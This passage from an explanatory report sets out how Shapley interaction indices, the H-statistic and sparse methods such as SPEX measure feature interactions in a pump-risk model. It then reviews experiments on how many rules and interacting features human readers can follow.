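For the pump, temperature and vibration can be added in two orders. If temperature goes first, it raises the risk from 5% to 15%, and vibration then raises it to 60%, so temperature gets 10 points and vibration gets 45. If vibration goes first, it gets 5 points and temperature gets 50. The averages are 30 points for temperature and 25 for vibration, which sum to 55, the full rise from 5% to 60%.

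An operator could easily take the 25 points to mean that curing the vibration would lower the risk by 25 points. In fact, it would lower the risk from 60% to 15%, which is 45 points. The additive model has exactly the same Shapley values, and there the 25 points are correct:

| | Pump model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of temperature | 30 | 30 |
| Shapley value of vibration | 25 | 25 |
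| Interaction | 40 | 0 |
| Fall in risk if only the vibration is cured | 45 | 25 |
| Fall in risk if only the temperature is cured | 50 | 30 |

With the pump model, fixing either problem removes most of the risk, so a crew can start with the quicker fix. The risk stays at 30% or higher with the additive model until the crew has fixed both. The crew can't tell from the Shapley values which situation it is in.

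### Splitting an output into single, pairwise and higher terms

The remedy is to list the interaction separately. Any model's output can be written as a constant, plus a term for each feature, plus a term for each pair, and so on:

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots+f_{1\dots n}(x)$$

For the pump with both readings high, this gives 60 = 5 + 10 + 5 + 40. The temperature has a main effect of 10 points, the vibration has one of 5, and the interaction is 40. To calculate the term for a set of features $S$, one starts with the output when all of $S$ have their actual values, then alternately subtracts and adds the outputs for its smaller subsets:

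$$f_S=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,\nu(L)$$

For a pair, this is the second difference. For three features, it is what remains after subtracting the constant, the three main effects and the three pairwise terms.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its main effect, half of every pairwise term it belongs to, a third of every three-way term, and so on. Temperature gets 10 + 40/2 = 30 and vibration gets 5 + 40/2 = 25. A feature can therefore have a Shapley value of zero and still matter a great deal, if one of its interactions raises the output and another lowers it.

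Splitting each interaction equally is a convention, which Belahcen and Mussard (2026) question in *Aumann-SHAP* for counterfactual explanations. These explanations state what would have had to differ for the model to give another output. In their example, a loan applicant could improve a credit score by opening a checking account and clearing a poor credit history, and doing both brings an extra gain. They argue that if this gain only starts once the applicant has an account, the account deserves more than half of it. Their method moves each feature to its new value in small steps and credits each step with the joint gain it produces. On a set of German credit records, this changed the apparent order of feature importance in 12.3% of cases. The order could help an operator decide what to fix first, but for the pump it is simpler to show the 40 points as a separate, undivided item.

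### Indices for more than two features

With a third reading, such as oil pressure, the interaction between temperature and vibration can depend on whether the pressure is normal. The Shapley interaction index averages the second difference over all such situations:

$$I_{ij}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{\nu(A\cup\{i,j\})-\nu(A\cup\{i\})-\nu(A\cup\{j\})+\nu(A)}{\binom{n-2}{|A|}}$$

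The pump example has only two features, so there is nothing to average and the index is 40. For Pelegrina and colleagues, a positive value means that two features complement each other, a negative value means that they are partly redundant, and zero means that they don't interact on average. Opposite interactions can cancel out in this average. If the interaction is +40 when the oil pressure is at its reference value and −40 when it is at its actual value, the index is zero.

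The index also counts the interaction twice. Its values for single features are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole output, here a rise of 55 points. Adding the pair's value gives 30 + 25 + 40 = 95 points. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, found that this double counting can exaggerate interactions or give them what looks like the wrong sign.

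Three newer indices restore the correct total in different ways:

- **n-Shapley values**, from Bordt and von Luxburg, keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups they show and correct the smaller ones. If they stop at pairs, they subtract half of each pairwise value from both of its features. As the limit on group size rises, they approach the full decomposition.
- **The Shapley-Taylor index**, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, keeps the effect of each feature starting from the reference case, with nothing else changed. If it stops at pairs, all larger interactions go into the pairwise values.
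- **Faith-Shap**, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) proposed in *Faith-Shap*, chooses the values whose sums come closest to the model's output over all combinations of features, and requires them to match exactly when no feature or every feature has its actual value.

For the pump, all three give 10, 5 and 40. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that they must agree whenever the model has no interactions larger than the groups the index can show, provided that the features are independent or that the method varies them independently. They can differ when there are larger interactions. Suppose a model's risk rises by 60 points only if four readings are all abnormal. The true effect of any one or two readings alone is zero. If all four are abnormal and the explanation stops at pairs, the indices give:

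| Index | Each of 4 readings | Each of 6 pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 15 | 20 | 180 |
| n-Shapley values | −15 | 20 | 60 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Faith-Shap | −12 | 18 | 60 |

An operator who sees "temperature: −12" would think the heat makes the pump safer, although no reading ever lowers this model's risk. Shapley-Taylor avoids that problem here, but it does worse in an example from Tsai and colleagues, where 11 people share a task that needs at least two people. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair loses 0.2 through friction. With all 11 people, the gains and losses cancel out, and Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair, even though a group of five would earn 3. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the actual values of 1 and −0.2.

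An index that only measures interactions between pairs of features cannot properly describe a four-way interaction. Comparing two such indices is still useful, because if they clearly disagree, the model may contain interactions among more features than the explanation shows.

### The H-statistic

All these indices explain one output at a time. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic instead measures how strongly two features interact across a whole dataset. It uses partial dependence, which is the model's average output when one or two features are fixed and the others take their values from the data. For each case $i$ in the data, let $P_i$ be this average with features $j$ and $k$ both fixed at the case's values, and let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the averages with only $j$ or only $k$ fixed. With all three shifted so that their means over the data are zero, the statistic is

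$$H_{jk}^2=\frac{\sum_i (P_i-p_i-q_i)^2}{\sum_i P_i^2}$$

The sums run over all the cases. The result is the share of the pair's joint effect that the two separate effects can't account for. It is 0 if the features don't interact.

$H^2$ is 0.35 for the 1,000 pump readings. The same model would score 0.21 in a plant where half of the readings were hot and, independently, half showed high vibration. $H^2$ therefore depends on both the model and the data it runs on.

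It can also be large for features that hardly matter, because when a pair has almost no effect on the output, the numerator and denominator are both tiny and noise can make the ratio high. This probably explains a result in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018). In a test where features 1 and 2 truly interacted, the statistic ranked two pairs of irrelevant features highest. Friedman and Popescu had warned that the ratio doesn't show how much an interaction matters to the model as a whole, and suggested dividing by the variation in the full output when looking only for influential interactions.

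They also recommend checking how large the statistic gets by chance. To do this, one generates artificial datasets from a model without interactions, trains a new model on each, and calculates its statistic. Only values well above the range found in these datasets count as evidence of an interaction. The procedure is slow because each dataset requires training a new model.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) tested the statistic on models trained on functions with known interactions. For a function with $k$ real interactions, Oh checked how many of the $k$ highest-ranked pairs were real. When pairs were ranked by the statistic, all of them were real for random forests, but only 54% were for boosted trees and 15% for neural networks. When they were ranked by Shapley interaction values averaged over many cases, all of them were real for every type of model.

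### Finding the few interactions that matter

The number of possible interactions grows very quickly with the number of features. A model with 50 features has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Exact Shapley values would take $2^{50}$ runs of the model, about a million billion. Comparing pairs with a single fixed reference case takes only 1,276 runs, but someone still has to look through 1,225 results.

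A quick check can sometimes reduce the number of pairs to test. Oh first measures how strongly each feature interacts with all the others taken together, then tests only the 66 pairs among the 12 strongest features. With 50 features, this took 4 seconds instead of 41 and found the same share of the pairs that truly interact.

Language models need a different approach because even a short text has hundreds of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress." Methods that score words one at a time give "never" and "fails" each a positive score, although the praise comes from the double negative they form together. Earlier interaction methods could find such pairs in texts of up to about 20 words, while SPEX can find them in texts of about 1,000.

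SPEX relies on sparsity, the observation that a few interactions usually determine most of the output. It masks different sets of words, runs the model on each version and describes the results with a Fourier transform:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of words left in the text. Each coefficient $F(T)$ measures how much the output depends on whether the number of words present from $T$ is odd or even. For the pump, the pair's coefficient is 10, a quarter of the second difference.

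SPEX avoids calculating every coefficient by choosing its masks according to an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a phone repair a garbled message. The masks sort the coefficients into groups, and because few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large one. Shifting the masks changes the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that depends on which words are in $T$, so SPEX can identify those words from the pattern. For a given setting, the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

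That is still about 20,000 runs for 100 words. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number to about a tenth:

1. Mask random sets of words and run the language model on each version.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the model's output from which words were left in.
3. Read the Fourier coefficients off the trees and keep the largest, typically about 200.
4. Refit these coefficients to the original results if that makes the predictions better.

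The boosted trees approximate the language model's behaviour on this one text. They work well because when several words interact strongly, some smaller groups of those words usually do too. In 20 samples, Butler and colleagues took the strongest interactions and removed one word from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest. A tree can therefore find a large interaction step by step, starting from smaller ones. It would probably miss an interaction that contained no strong smaller ones, for the same reason that the closed-box method failed on XOR.

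On four tasks with up to 512 inputs, ProxySPEX reproduced the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than a method that scores each input separately. The language models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Sparsity also isn't guaranteed. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained to predict incomes relied on interactions among many features at once.

Sparse search makes explanations easier to compute, but they are still hard to read. An explanation of a single text can have 200 coefficients, and no operator will read them all. Explaining a 256-word review also took up to about 16,000 model runs, which is practical for investigating one bad answer but not for explaining every answer.

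Interactions can also improve estimates of ordinary Shapley values, because a surrogate that includes them fits the model better. *PolySHAP* (2026) found that adding some of the larger interactions helped and that adding all interactions up to a given size helped most. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), accuracy first improved as the number of interactions grew, then got worse, because the surrogate began to fit noise. Whether more interactions help probably depends on how many model runs are available. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reports that other current estimators of interactions are either slow or inaccurate, and also uses tree-based surrogates.

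### How correlated features distort the measures

To calculate an interaction, a program has to decide what the model sees when a reading is "missing". The 40 points for the pump assume that a missing reading is normal. Marginal sampling instead fills the gap with a value from a random past reading. Conditional sampling also uses past readings, but only those that match the values still in place, so a missing vibration value for a hot pump comes from another hot reading. This choice changes the result:

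| Missing value replaced by | Interaction in the pump model | Interaction in the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| A normal value | 40 | 0 |
| Marginal sampling | 32 | 0 |
| Conditional sampling | 25 | −4 |

With conditional sampling, the additive model seems to have a small negative interaction of −4, although it only adds two numbers. The −4 comes from the data, in which hot pumps vibrate more often than cool ones. A high temperature therefore already suggests a high vibration, so the information in the two readings partly overlaps. Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional sampling agree only if the features are independent.

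Conditional sampling can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. If vibration were high exactly when temperature was, both readings would get the same Shapley value even if the model used only temperature. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that the Shapley-Taylor index has this problem too, and that marginal sampling avoids it. But marginal sampling, like TREPAN's method of generating cases, can combine values that never occur together, and the model's outputs for those combinations may be meaningless.

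Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prefer conditional sampling because it preserves the patterns in the data. They separate synergy, where features contribute more together than separately, from redundancy, where features share information. They prove that neither Shapley values nor Faith-Shap can distinguish the two. To check whether Shapley values are safe to use, they suggest training an additive model on the same data. Shapley values are generally safe if the additive model is as accurate as the original or can easily imitate its outputs. The pump model fails this check because no additive model can reproduce its four risks.

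Oh uses marginal sampling by default and recommends reporting both marginal and conditional results when features are strongly correlated. Marginal sampling or a normal reference value seems better for an operator, who usually wants to know what the model will do if one reading changes. Conditional sampling is more useful for a data scientist looking for redundant sensors.

Correlation can also introduce interactions into the model that are absent from the process. Suppose two sensors measure nearly the same temperature and the risk rises with the square of that temperature. A model can fit the data equally well by squaring one reading or by multiplying the two, but only the multiplication is an interaction. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious. For tree-based models, they propose favoring splits on features already used in the same branch over splits on new ones. This makes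 highly correlated features less likely to appear in the same rule.

A spurious interaction still accurately describes the model, so an operator who wants to know why an alarm went off should see it. But engineers should be suspicious of it when they are trying to learn about the pump.

### Substitution, gating and reversal

Two interactions with the same score can require different responses. Suppose a model raises an alarm if either of two sensors reads high, and both do. The sensors are substitutes, so the alarm continues until both readings come down. Now suppose a different model raises an alarm only if both sensors read high, and just one does. The normal reading blocks the effect of the high one, which Oh calls gating. The alarm will start if the normal reading also becomes high.

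If each sensor reads high half the time, independently of the other, the two cases have the same interaction score. With 1 for an alarm and 0 for none, marginal sampling gives:

$$\text{Either sensor, both high: } 1-1-1+0.75=-0.25$$

$$\text{Both sensors needed, one high: } 0-0.5-0+0.25=-0.25$$

A negative score therefore doesn't always mean redundancy. To separate such cases, Oh proposed a taxonomy in August 2026 that compares two effects of each feature. The standalone effect is the average change in the output when the feature's present value replaces its value in random past cases. The in-context effect is the average difference between the present output and the outputs when past values replace the feature's present one. The program also measures how much the other features achieve without it. From these, it assigns one of six labels:

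| Label | What the comparison shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Neither effect is large enough to matter | A sensor that the model ignores |
| Standalone | Both effects are about the same | Temperature in the additive model |
| Amplified | The effect is larger in context | Temperature when vibration is also high |
| Redundant | The effect is smaller in context, and the other features make up for at least half of the loss | Either of two sensors that can trigger the alarm alone, when both are high |
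| Gated | The effect is smaller in context, and nothing makes up for it | Temperature when vibration is normal |
| Reversed | The effect changes direction in context | Cooling water that usually lowers the risk but is now hotter than the bearing |

In the pump model, a high temperature has a standalone effect of 13 points. Its in-context effect rises to 45 points when vibration is also high, so temperature is amplified, and falls to 9 points when vibration is normal, so temperature is gated.

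Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on functions with known behaviour. Labels based only on the signs and sizes of Shapley interaction values never separated redundant from gated features. The new method correctly identified 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones, and nearly all the amplified, reversed and standalone ones. An operator would get the wrong advice in about a quarter of the redundant and gated cases, where the distinction matters most.

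Other methods can also provide this information. Applying the same taxonomy to Shapley interaction values, together with the combined credit of all other features, was about as accurate overall as Oh's method. Dedicated interaction indices were slightly better at finding which pairs interact. The labels mainly describe in words what the numbers already contain.

That description can differ greatly between features with the same score. On four real datasets, Oh compared features with nearly identical Shapley values and found that 45% to 57% of the pairs had different labels. These figures cover only clear cases, about a quarter of the features examined. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking raised the predicted charge for every smoker. Its interaction with body-mass index added about $7,200 on average for smokers with an index of 30 or more and subtracted about $8,800 for other smokers.

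The labels depend on how large an effect must be to count. Labels for trained models matched those for the true function in 95% of cases at the default threshold, but in only 60% to 70% at a tenth of that threshold. When two features were almost identical, boosted trees relied mostly on one, and the method labelled the other inactive 72% of the time. That label is correct for the model, but if the features are sensor readings, an operator might conclude that the second sensor is useless when it could back up the first. Oh didn't test the labels on people.

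## How many rules and interacting features can people follow?

Most designers of extraction methods judge readability by counting rules, conditions or features. Experiments with readers suggest that longer rule sets mainly take more time, but that there is a limit to how many interacting features people can follow. People can usually work out how three features act together, have trouble with four, and do no better than guessing with five.

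### What slows readers down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran six online experiments to find out which properties of a rule set make it hard to use. They wrote the rule sets by hand. Three experiments were about the food preferences of aliens and three about medicines for sick aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. For example, a rule might be that an alien who is calm, or who is grumpy on a rainy day, wants dairy products or vegetables. The rules stayed on the screen, next to a list of which foods or medicines belonged to which group.

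For each question, participants had to predict what the rules would recommend, check whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict on a recommendation.

For each topic, one experiment varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each line's output. Another varied the number of defined concepts (1, 3 or 5), which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. The pump's rules could define "bearing wear" as high temperature together with high vibration and use that name in later lines, or they could spell out both conditions each time. The last experiment varied how often the facts in the question appeared in the rules.

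The table shows the estimated change in answering time, in seconds:

| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more defined concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant terms | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Defined concepts had a statistically significant effect for both topics, as did naming them separately. Repetition had no significant effect for either. Extra lines had a significant effect for only one topic after a strict correction for the number of tests. Lage and colleagues write that this topic was recipes, but the p-values in their table indicate that it was medicines.

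Added concepts slowed readers more than added lines partly because of how the experiments were designed. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on the same experiments, explains that every question about concepts required the reader to work through all of them. Readers could skip many of the extra lines after a glance. Six seconds is therefore closer to the time a necessary reasoning step takes, and one second to the time it takes to skim a line.

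Searching by eye through the 1,485 rules that ECLAIRE extracted for the MiniBooNE task would take about 25 minutes at one second per line. This is a rough guess, because Lage and colleagues tested no rule set longer than ten lines.

Lage and colleagues had expected separate names to help by making the lines shorter, but people were faster with one long line than with two short ones, perhaps because they had to look at another part of the screen for a separate definition and then look back. The names may also have been too strange. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier run by the same group, in which one rule set used "windy" for an alien that was coughing or checking the news. An operator, by contrast, already knows what bearing wear is. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which recognizable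 intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster, and they suggest testing whether familiar names would reverse their result.

The earlier run included only verification questions, but the pattern was similar. Lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repetition did.

The small effect of repetition matters for the design of rule sets, because researchers have worked hard to prevent rules from overlapping. Lage and colleagues suggest focusing on length and on how new concepts enter the rules. But their result applies to rules that a reader can look up one by one, and it probably doesn't carry over to methods such as RuleFit and SIRUS, which add up or average all the rules that apply.

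*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) points out that, with such methods, two rules about the same feature can apply at once and push the prediction in opposite directions, and several rules can use the same feature with different limits. Suppose one rule adds 10 points to the pump's risk above 80 °C, another adds 6 above 85 °C, and a third subtracts 4 above 90 °C. At 92 °C all three apply, so the reader has to combine them to find that heat adds 12 points. The analysis counts overlaps in fitted models but doesn't measure how well people cope with them.

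### Questions about changes are the hardest

The type of question had a significant effect on accuracy, but none of the kinds of complexity that Lage and colleagues varied did. In most of the experiments, people were slowest on questions about changes, taking 9 to 21 seconds longer than for a prediction, and they also made more mistakes. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering such a question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a prediction with the medicines, and less than a fifth with the recipes. At those odds, someone who got 95% of the predictions right would get roughly 80% of the questions about changes right. Guessing would get about half of them right, since the only options were yes and no.

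What-if questions are the closest to those operators ask. To answer "If I cool the bearing to 75 °C, will the alarm stop?", an operator has to go through the rules twice, once with the present readings and once with the new ones, and compare the results. Researchers who test rules only by asking people to predict outputs will overestimate how well operators can use the rules to plan.

The wording of the question can also hide differences between explanations. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four simplified forms of loan and fraud models, and asked people how a stated condition affected the prediction. For every form, between 92% and 100% of the answers were correct. This suggests that people can interpret single conditions in all four forms, but the question didn't require them to combine conditions.

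The steady accuracy in the alien experiments has two likely causes. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and set no time limit, so people could make up for a harder rule set by taking longer. They also analysed only the people who had shown they could do the task, 367 of the 900 recruited. Nearly all the others had got at least one practice question wrong in each of two rounds. Some were probably rushing to collect their payment, but Lage and colleagues also think the task was hard for laypeople because they had designed it with expert users in mind.

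Their times also come only from correct answers, so they leave out anyone who got lost in a ten-line rule set and gave up.

### Rule sets, rule lists and tables

The form of the rules can matter as much as their number. Lage and colleagues chose rule sets partly because of a 2016 experiment at Stanford University. In that experiment, 47 students from a data-mining course each saw either a rule set or a rule list for diagnosing diseases. The students had to describe in words which patients the model assigned to a disease and answer true-or-false questions, such as whether two given symptoms were enough to be sure of a diagnosis.

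| | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false answer | 28 | 36 |

A common mistake with the list was to read a line without considering the lines above it. The same mistake is easy to make with the pump's rule list.

The comparison isn't quite fair to lists, however, because the rule set and the list came from different learning programs and differed in content. The list left out two of the six diseases. The experimenters had also developed the program that produced the rule set. Still, 17% is so low that differences in content probably don't explain all of it. The gap was much smaller for the true-or-false questions, so a list may be tolerable for checking one case but bad for understanding a whole model.

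In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules (which test weighted sums). People were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with any other format, and they voted tables the easiest to use.

A decision table lists every combination of conditions with its output, as the table of the pump's four risks does. The reader finds the matching cell and doesn't need to consider precedence or unstated conditions. But a full table doubles in size with each added yes-or-no condition, so five conditions give 32 cells and ten give 1,024. Designers can merge cells with the same output, but a table with many interacting conditions has few cells to merge. Tables are probably best for small models or for one part of a larger one.

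Short explanations aren't always easier to understand. Lage and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people sometimes found larger models more interpretable, and one in which more complete explanations helped people understand how a recommendation system worked. A very short rule set may leave out a condition that the reader needs to understand the others.

### Why interactions have a limit

The common estimate that working memory holds about seven items goes back to a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Later researchers put the limit at three to five. An item can contain a lot of information if the person recognizes it as a unit. For example, someone who knows the three American agencies can remember the nine letters "CIAFBINSA" as three items.

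Miller's figure is about how many separate items people can keep in mind, but operators don't have to keep a rule set in mind when it's on a screen. An operator with a reading of 84 °C and 8 mm/s can check the first rule, drop it if a condition fails, and go on to the next. The operator only has to remember the reading and the current rule, so checking a hundred rules takes longer than checking ten but doesn't require remembering more at once.

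Interactions don't allow this. The pump model's interaction of 40 points depends on all four of its predicted risks. Someone who knows only that a hot pump has a higher risk than a cool one can't tell whether there is an interaction at all. With a third feature, the reader has to compare two interactions. Suppose that when the oil pressure is low, the risk is 20% if temperature and vibration are both normal, 40% if only temperature is high, 30% if only vibration is high, and 70% if both are. The interaction between temperature and vibration is then

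$$70-40-30+20=20 \text{ percentage points}$$

The extra risk from heat and vibration together is 40 points with normal oil pressure and 20 points with low oil pressure, so the three-way interaction is 20 − 40 = −20 points. Low oil pressure therefore halves the extra risk. With a fourth feature, such as the load on the pump, the reader would also have to understand how this halving depends on the load. They would need 16 risks for that, one for each combination of feature values, and 32 with a fifth feature.

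In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues looked for the limit on how many interacting features people can follow. They showed 30 academic staff and graduate students bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics and had them fill in incomplete descriptions to match the graphs. The participants all had experience interpreting this type of data. A two-way problem might be about whether people's preference for fresh over frozen cakes is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate ones. Larger problems added more features, each with two possible values.

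Halford and colleagues kept the amount of material as constant as they could. For example, they compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same total number of bars. A drop in performance would then come from the number of features people had to relate to each other, not from the number of bars.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they performed at chance on a five-way interaction. Some reported that everything "fell apart" on the four-way problems and they had to start again, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). Halford and colleagues conclude that four variables are at the limit of what people can process.

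Thirty people is a small sample, but these were practised readers of graphs, so others are unlikely to do much better on unfamiliar data. The pump's four rules contain the whole interaction, because each gives one of the four risks. An operator can look up any of these risks without understanding how temperature and vibration interact. But they have to compare two rules to find the effect of a single change, and all four to know when cooling the pump helps most. Given the experiment's results, a rule set for five interacting features can be easy to look things up in but almost impossible to understand as a whole.

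A good description can help people follow an interaction among more features than they could keep track of separately. The rule "Alarm if at least three of five readings are abnormal" contains a five-way interaction in the mathematical sense, because part of its effect remains after subtracting the effects of all smaller groups of readings. It is still easy to understand, because the reader only has to count abnormal readings, which turns five features into one number. M-of-N rules work the same way. A designer should therefore look for a count or a familiar concept that combines the features before concluding that an interaction is too large to explain.

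Without such a shortcut, the designer has to choose between listing four-way and five-way interactions, which few readers can follow, and stopping at pairs, which can misrepresent the model. For example, a heat reading that never lowers the risk can get a negative score when the explanation covers only pairs.

### Eight features and a wrong price

Even features that don't interact can overload a reader. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted features. For example, each bathroom raised the predicted price by $350,000. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. Within each group, some saw the weights and others saw only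 the predictions. For ordinary apartments, all participants got the same predictions.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst of the four groups, behind even people who saw no weights. Understanding the small model better didn't lead people to follow it more closely, although accepting its predictions would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments.

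The last apartments in the test were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models priced it too high because they had no interaction between bedrooms and bathrooms, so a third bathroom added as much to a one-bedroom apartment as to a large one. People who saw the weights had the information to notice this, but they corrected the price less than people who didn't see them.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, and got very similar results. They then tried to find the cause. In their third experiment, people made their own estimates before they learned about the model, and those who later saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than people who saw the weights in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note that the apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage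 of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

Information overload fits these results well, since people who are busy with a model's weights pay less attention to the case itself. An operator studying why a model predicts a low risk might overlook an odd combination of readings that they would otherwise have noticed. However, the participants were laypeople judging apartments, and an experienced operator may notice odd readings without prompting.

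### Rules that people have to remember

A trainee might study a model's rules to learn a task, then work without them. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this helps, using a game equivalent to noughts and crosses. Players take turns occupying territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game was disguised this way to keep participants from using what they knew about noughts and crosses.

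A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule is to choose a move that gives the player two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two parts of a winning line with the third still free. The three-move rule is to make one pair, consider the position after the opponent's reply, and then apply the two-move rule.

All participants took a test of 15 positions, practised on nine more with the correct answers, and then took a second test. During practice, one group also saw explanations based on the program's rules. Of 90 people recruited online, Ai and colleagues analysed 58 with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group. The explanations made no difference on positions that take one move to win. On two-move positions, people who had seen the explanations did significantly better than those who had practised without them. On three-move positions,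 their performance fell after they saw the explanations.

Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" to account for this. They suggest that a rule helps a learner only if it meets two requirements. Applying it must take clearly less mental work than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule fails here, because it only tells people to look for the winning move. The rules must also be simple enough to learn. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn by searching through possible sets of rules, and that a group can handle at most

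$$B=m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

of them. Here $n$ is the largest number of rules that everyone in the group can take in, $m$ is the number of templates a rule can follow, $p$ is the number of basic concepts, and $j$ is the largest number of conditions in a template. For this game, $m=4$, $p=2$ and $j=2$, so $B=32^n$. Ai and colleagues put $n$ at two for the online participants and four for a group of students. That gives about 1,000 possibilities for the online group and a million for the students. The three-move strategy consists of seven rules, which gives 34 billion. People who try to learn it would pick up only fragments, which could be worse than nothing.

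The idea is plausible, but the evidence for the exact numbers is weak. Ai and colleagues based the values of two and four on how much of the three-move strategy participants in the same experiments could describe in writing afterwards, so the formula didn't predict the result in advance. The student group had only 13 members. In three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, the explanations had no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well. The finding that explanations can harm learners deserves more attention than the exact limits.

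The limits of two and four rules also look very low next to the ten lines that readers in the alien experiments could handle. Memory probably explains much of the difference, because those readers had the rules in front of them, while the players had to remember what they had learned.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) supports this explanation. In an experiment with data on wine quality and mushrooms, people who had learned from rules did significantly better when the rules were visible than when they weren't, while people who had learned from feature weights did about equally well either way. The complexity of the explanations had no significant effect. Rules worked better for mushrooms and weights for wine, though the tree behind the mushroom rules was also slightly smaller. Rules should therefore stay on the operator's screen, but a few weights may work better than a set of rules for training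 people to work from memory.

### Trained operators under time pressure

None of these experiments tested trained operators on their own equipment, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse results from them.

Training should help most with concepts. A maintenance engineer who reads "cavitation" in a rule doesn't need to look it up and may see at once which readings belong to it. With experience, an engineer can also group several readings into one familiar situation, so that a pattern across six gauges takes up no more working memory than a single item. If so, the limit of four variables would apply to situations or subsystems rather than individual sensors. But Halford and colleagues used invented data, so their experiment can't show how far expertise extends the limit.

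Even experts can't read every model. Ai and colleagues mention early work on chess endgames in which experts struggled to understand a learned decision tree because it was so complex. Some later researchers, following Miller, limited each definition in their chess programs to about seven rules. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, 2017), however, reports that graduate students in machine learning did at least as well with extracted trees as with other interpretable models when working out which changes would alter a prediction. These students knew how to read a tree, which most operators have never learned. Operators do know the plant, and it is unclear which kind of knowledge matters more.

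Time pressure would probably make rules harder to follow. In pilot studies for the alien experiments, Lage and colleagues asked some people to answer quickly or within a time limit. Accuracy fell sharply, because people preferred a guess to no answer. Participants in the main experiments could take the extra seconds they needed for each line and concept without penalty, but people under time pressure would make mistakes instead. If an operator has 30 seconds to deal with an alarm, five new concepts at six seconds each would use up all of that time.

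In a 1998 University of Queensland statement, Halford similarly said that operators typically have the knowledge and skills they need, but have to integrate too much information in a single decision. In the university's 2005 account of the graph experiment, Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task and not take everything into account. Halford thought this most likely under time pressure or when unusual combinations of circumstances arise. A plant upset involves both, though the graph experiment didn't test this claim.

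## When does a readable rule mislead?

The experiments with aliens and medicines tested whether people could apply rules correctly. An operator also has to decide whether to believe a rule and what to do about it, and can get either decision wrong even after reading every condition correctly.

### Longer rules can seem more believable

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) distinguish comprehensibility (whether people can apply a rule without mistakes) from plausibility (whether they accept it). Because extraction programs usually favor short rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether readers also find short rules more plausible.

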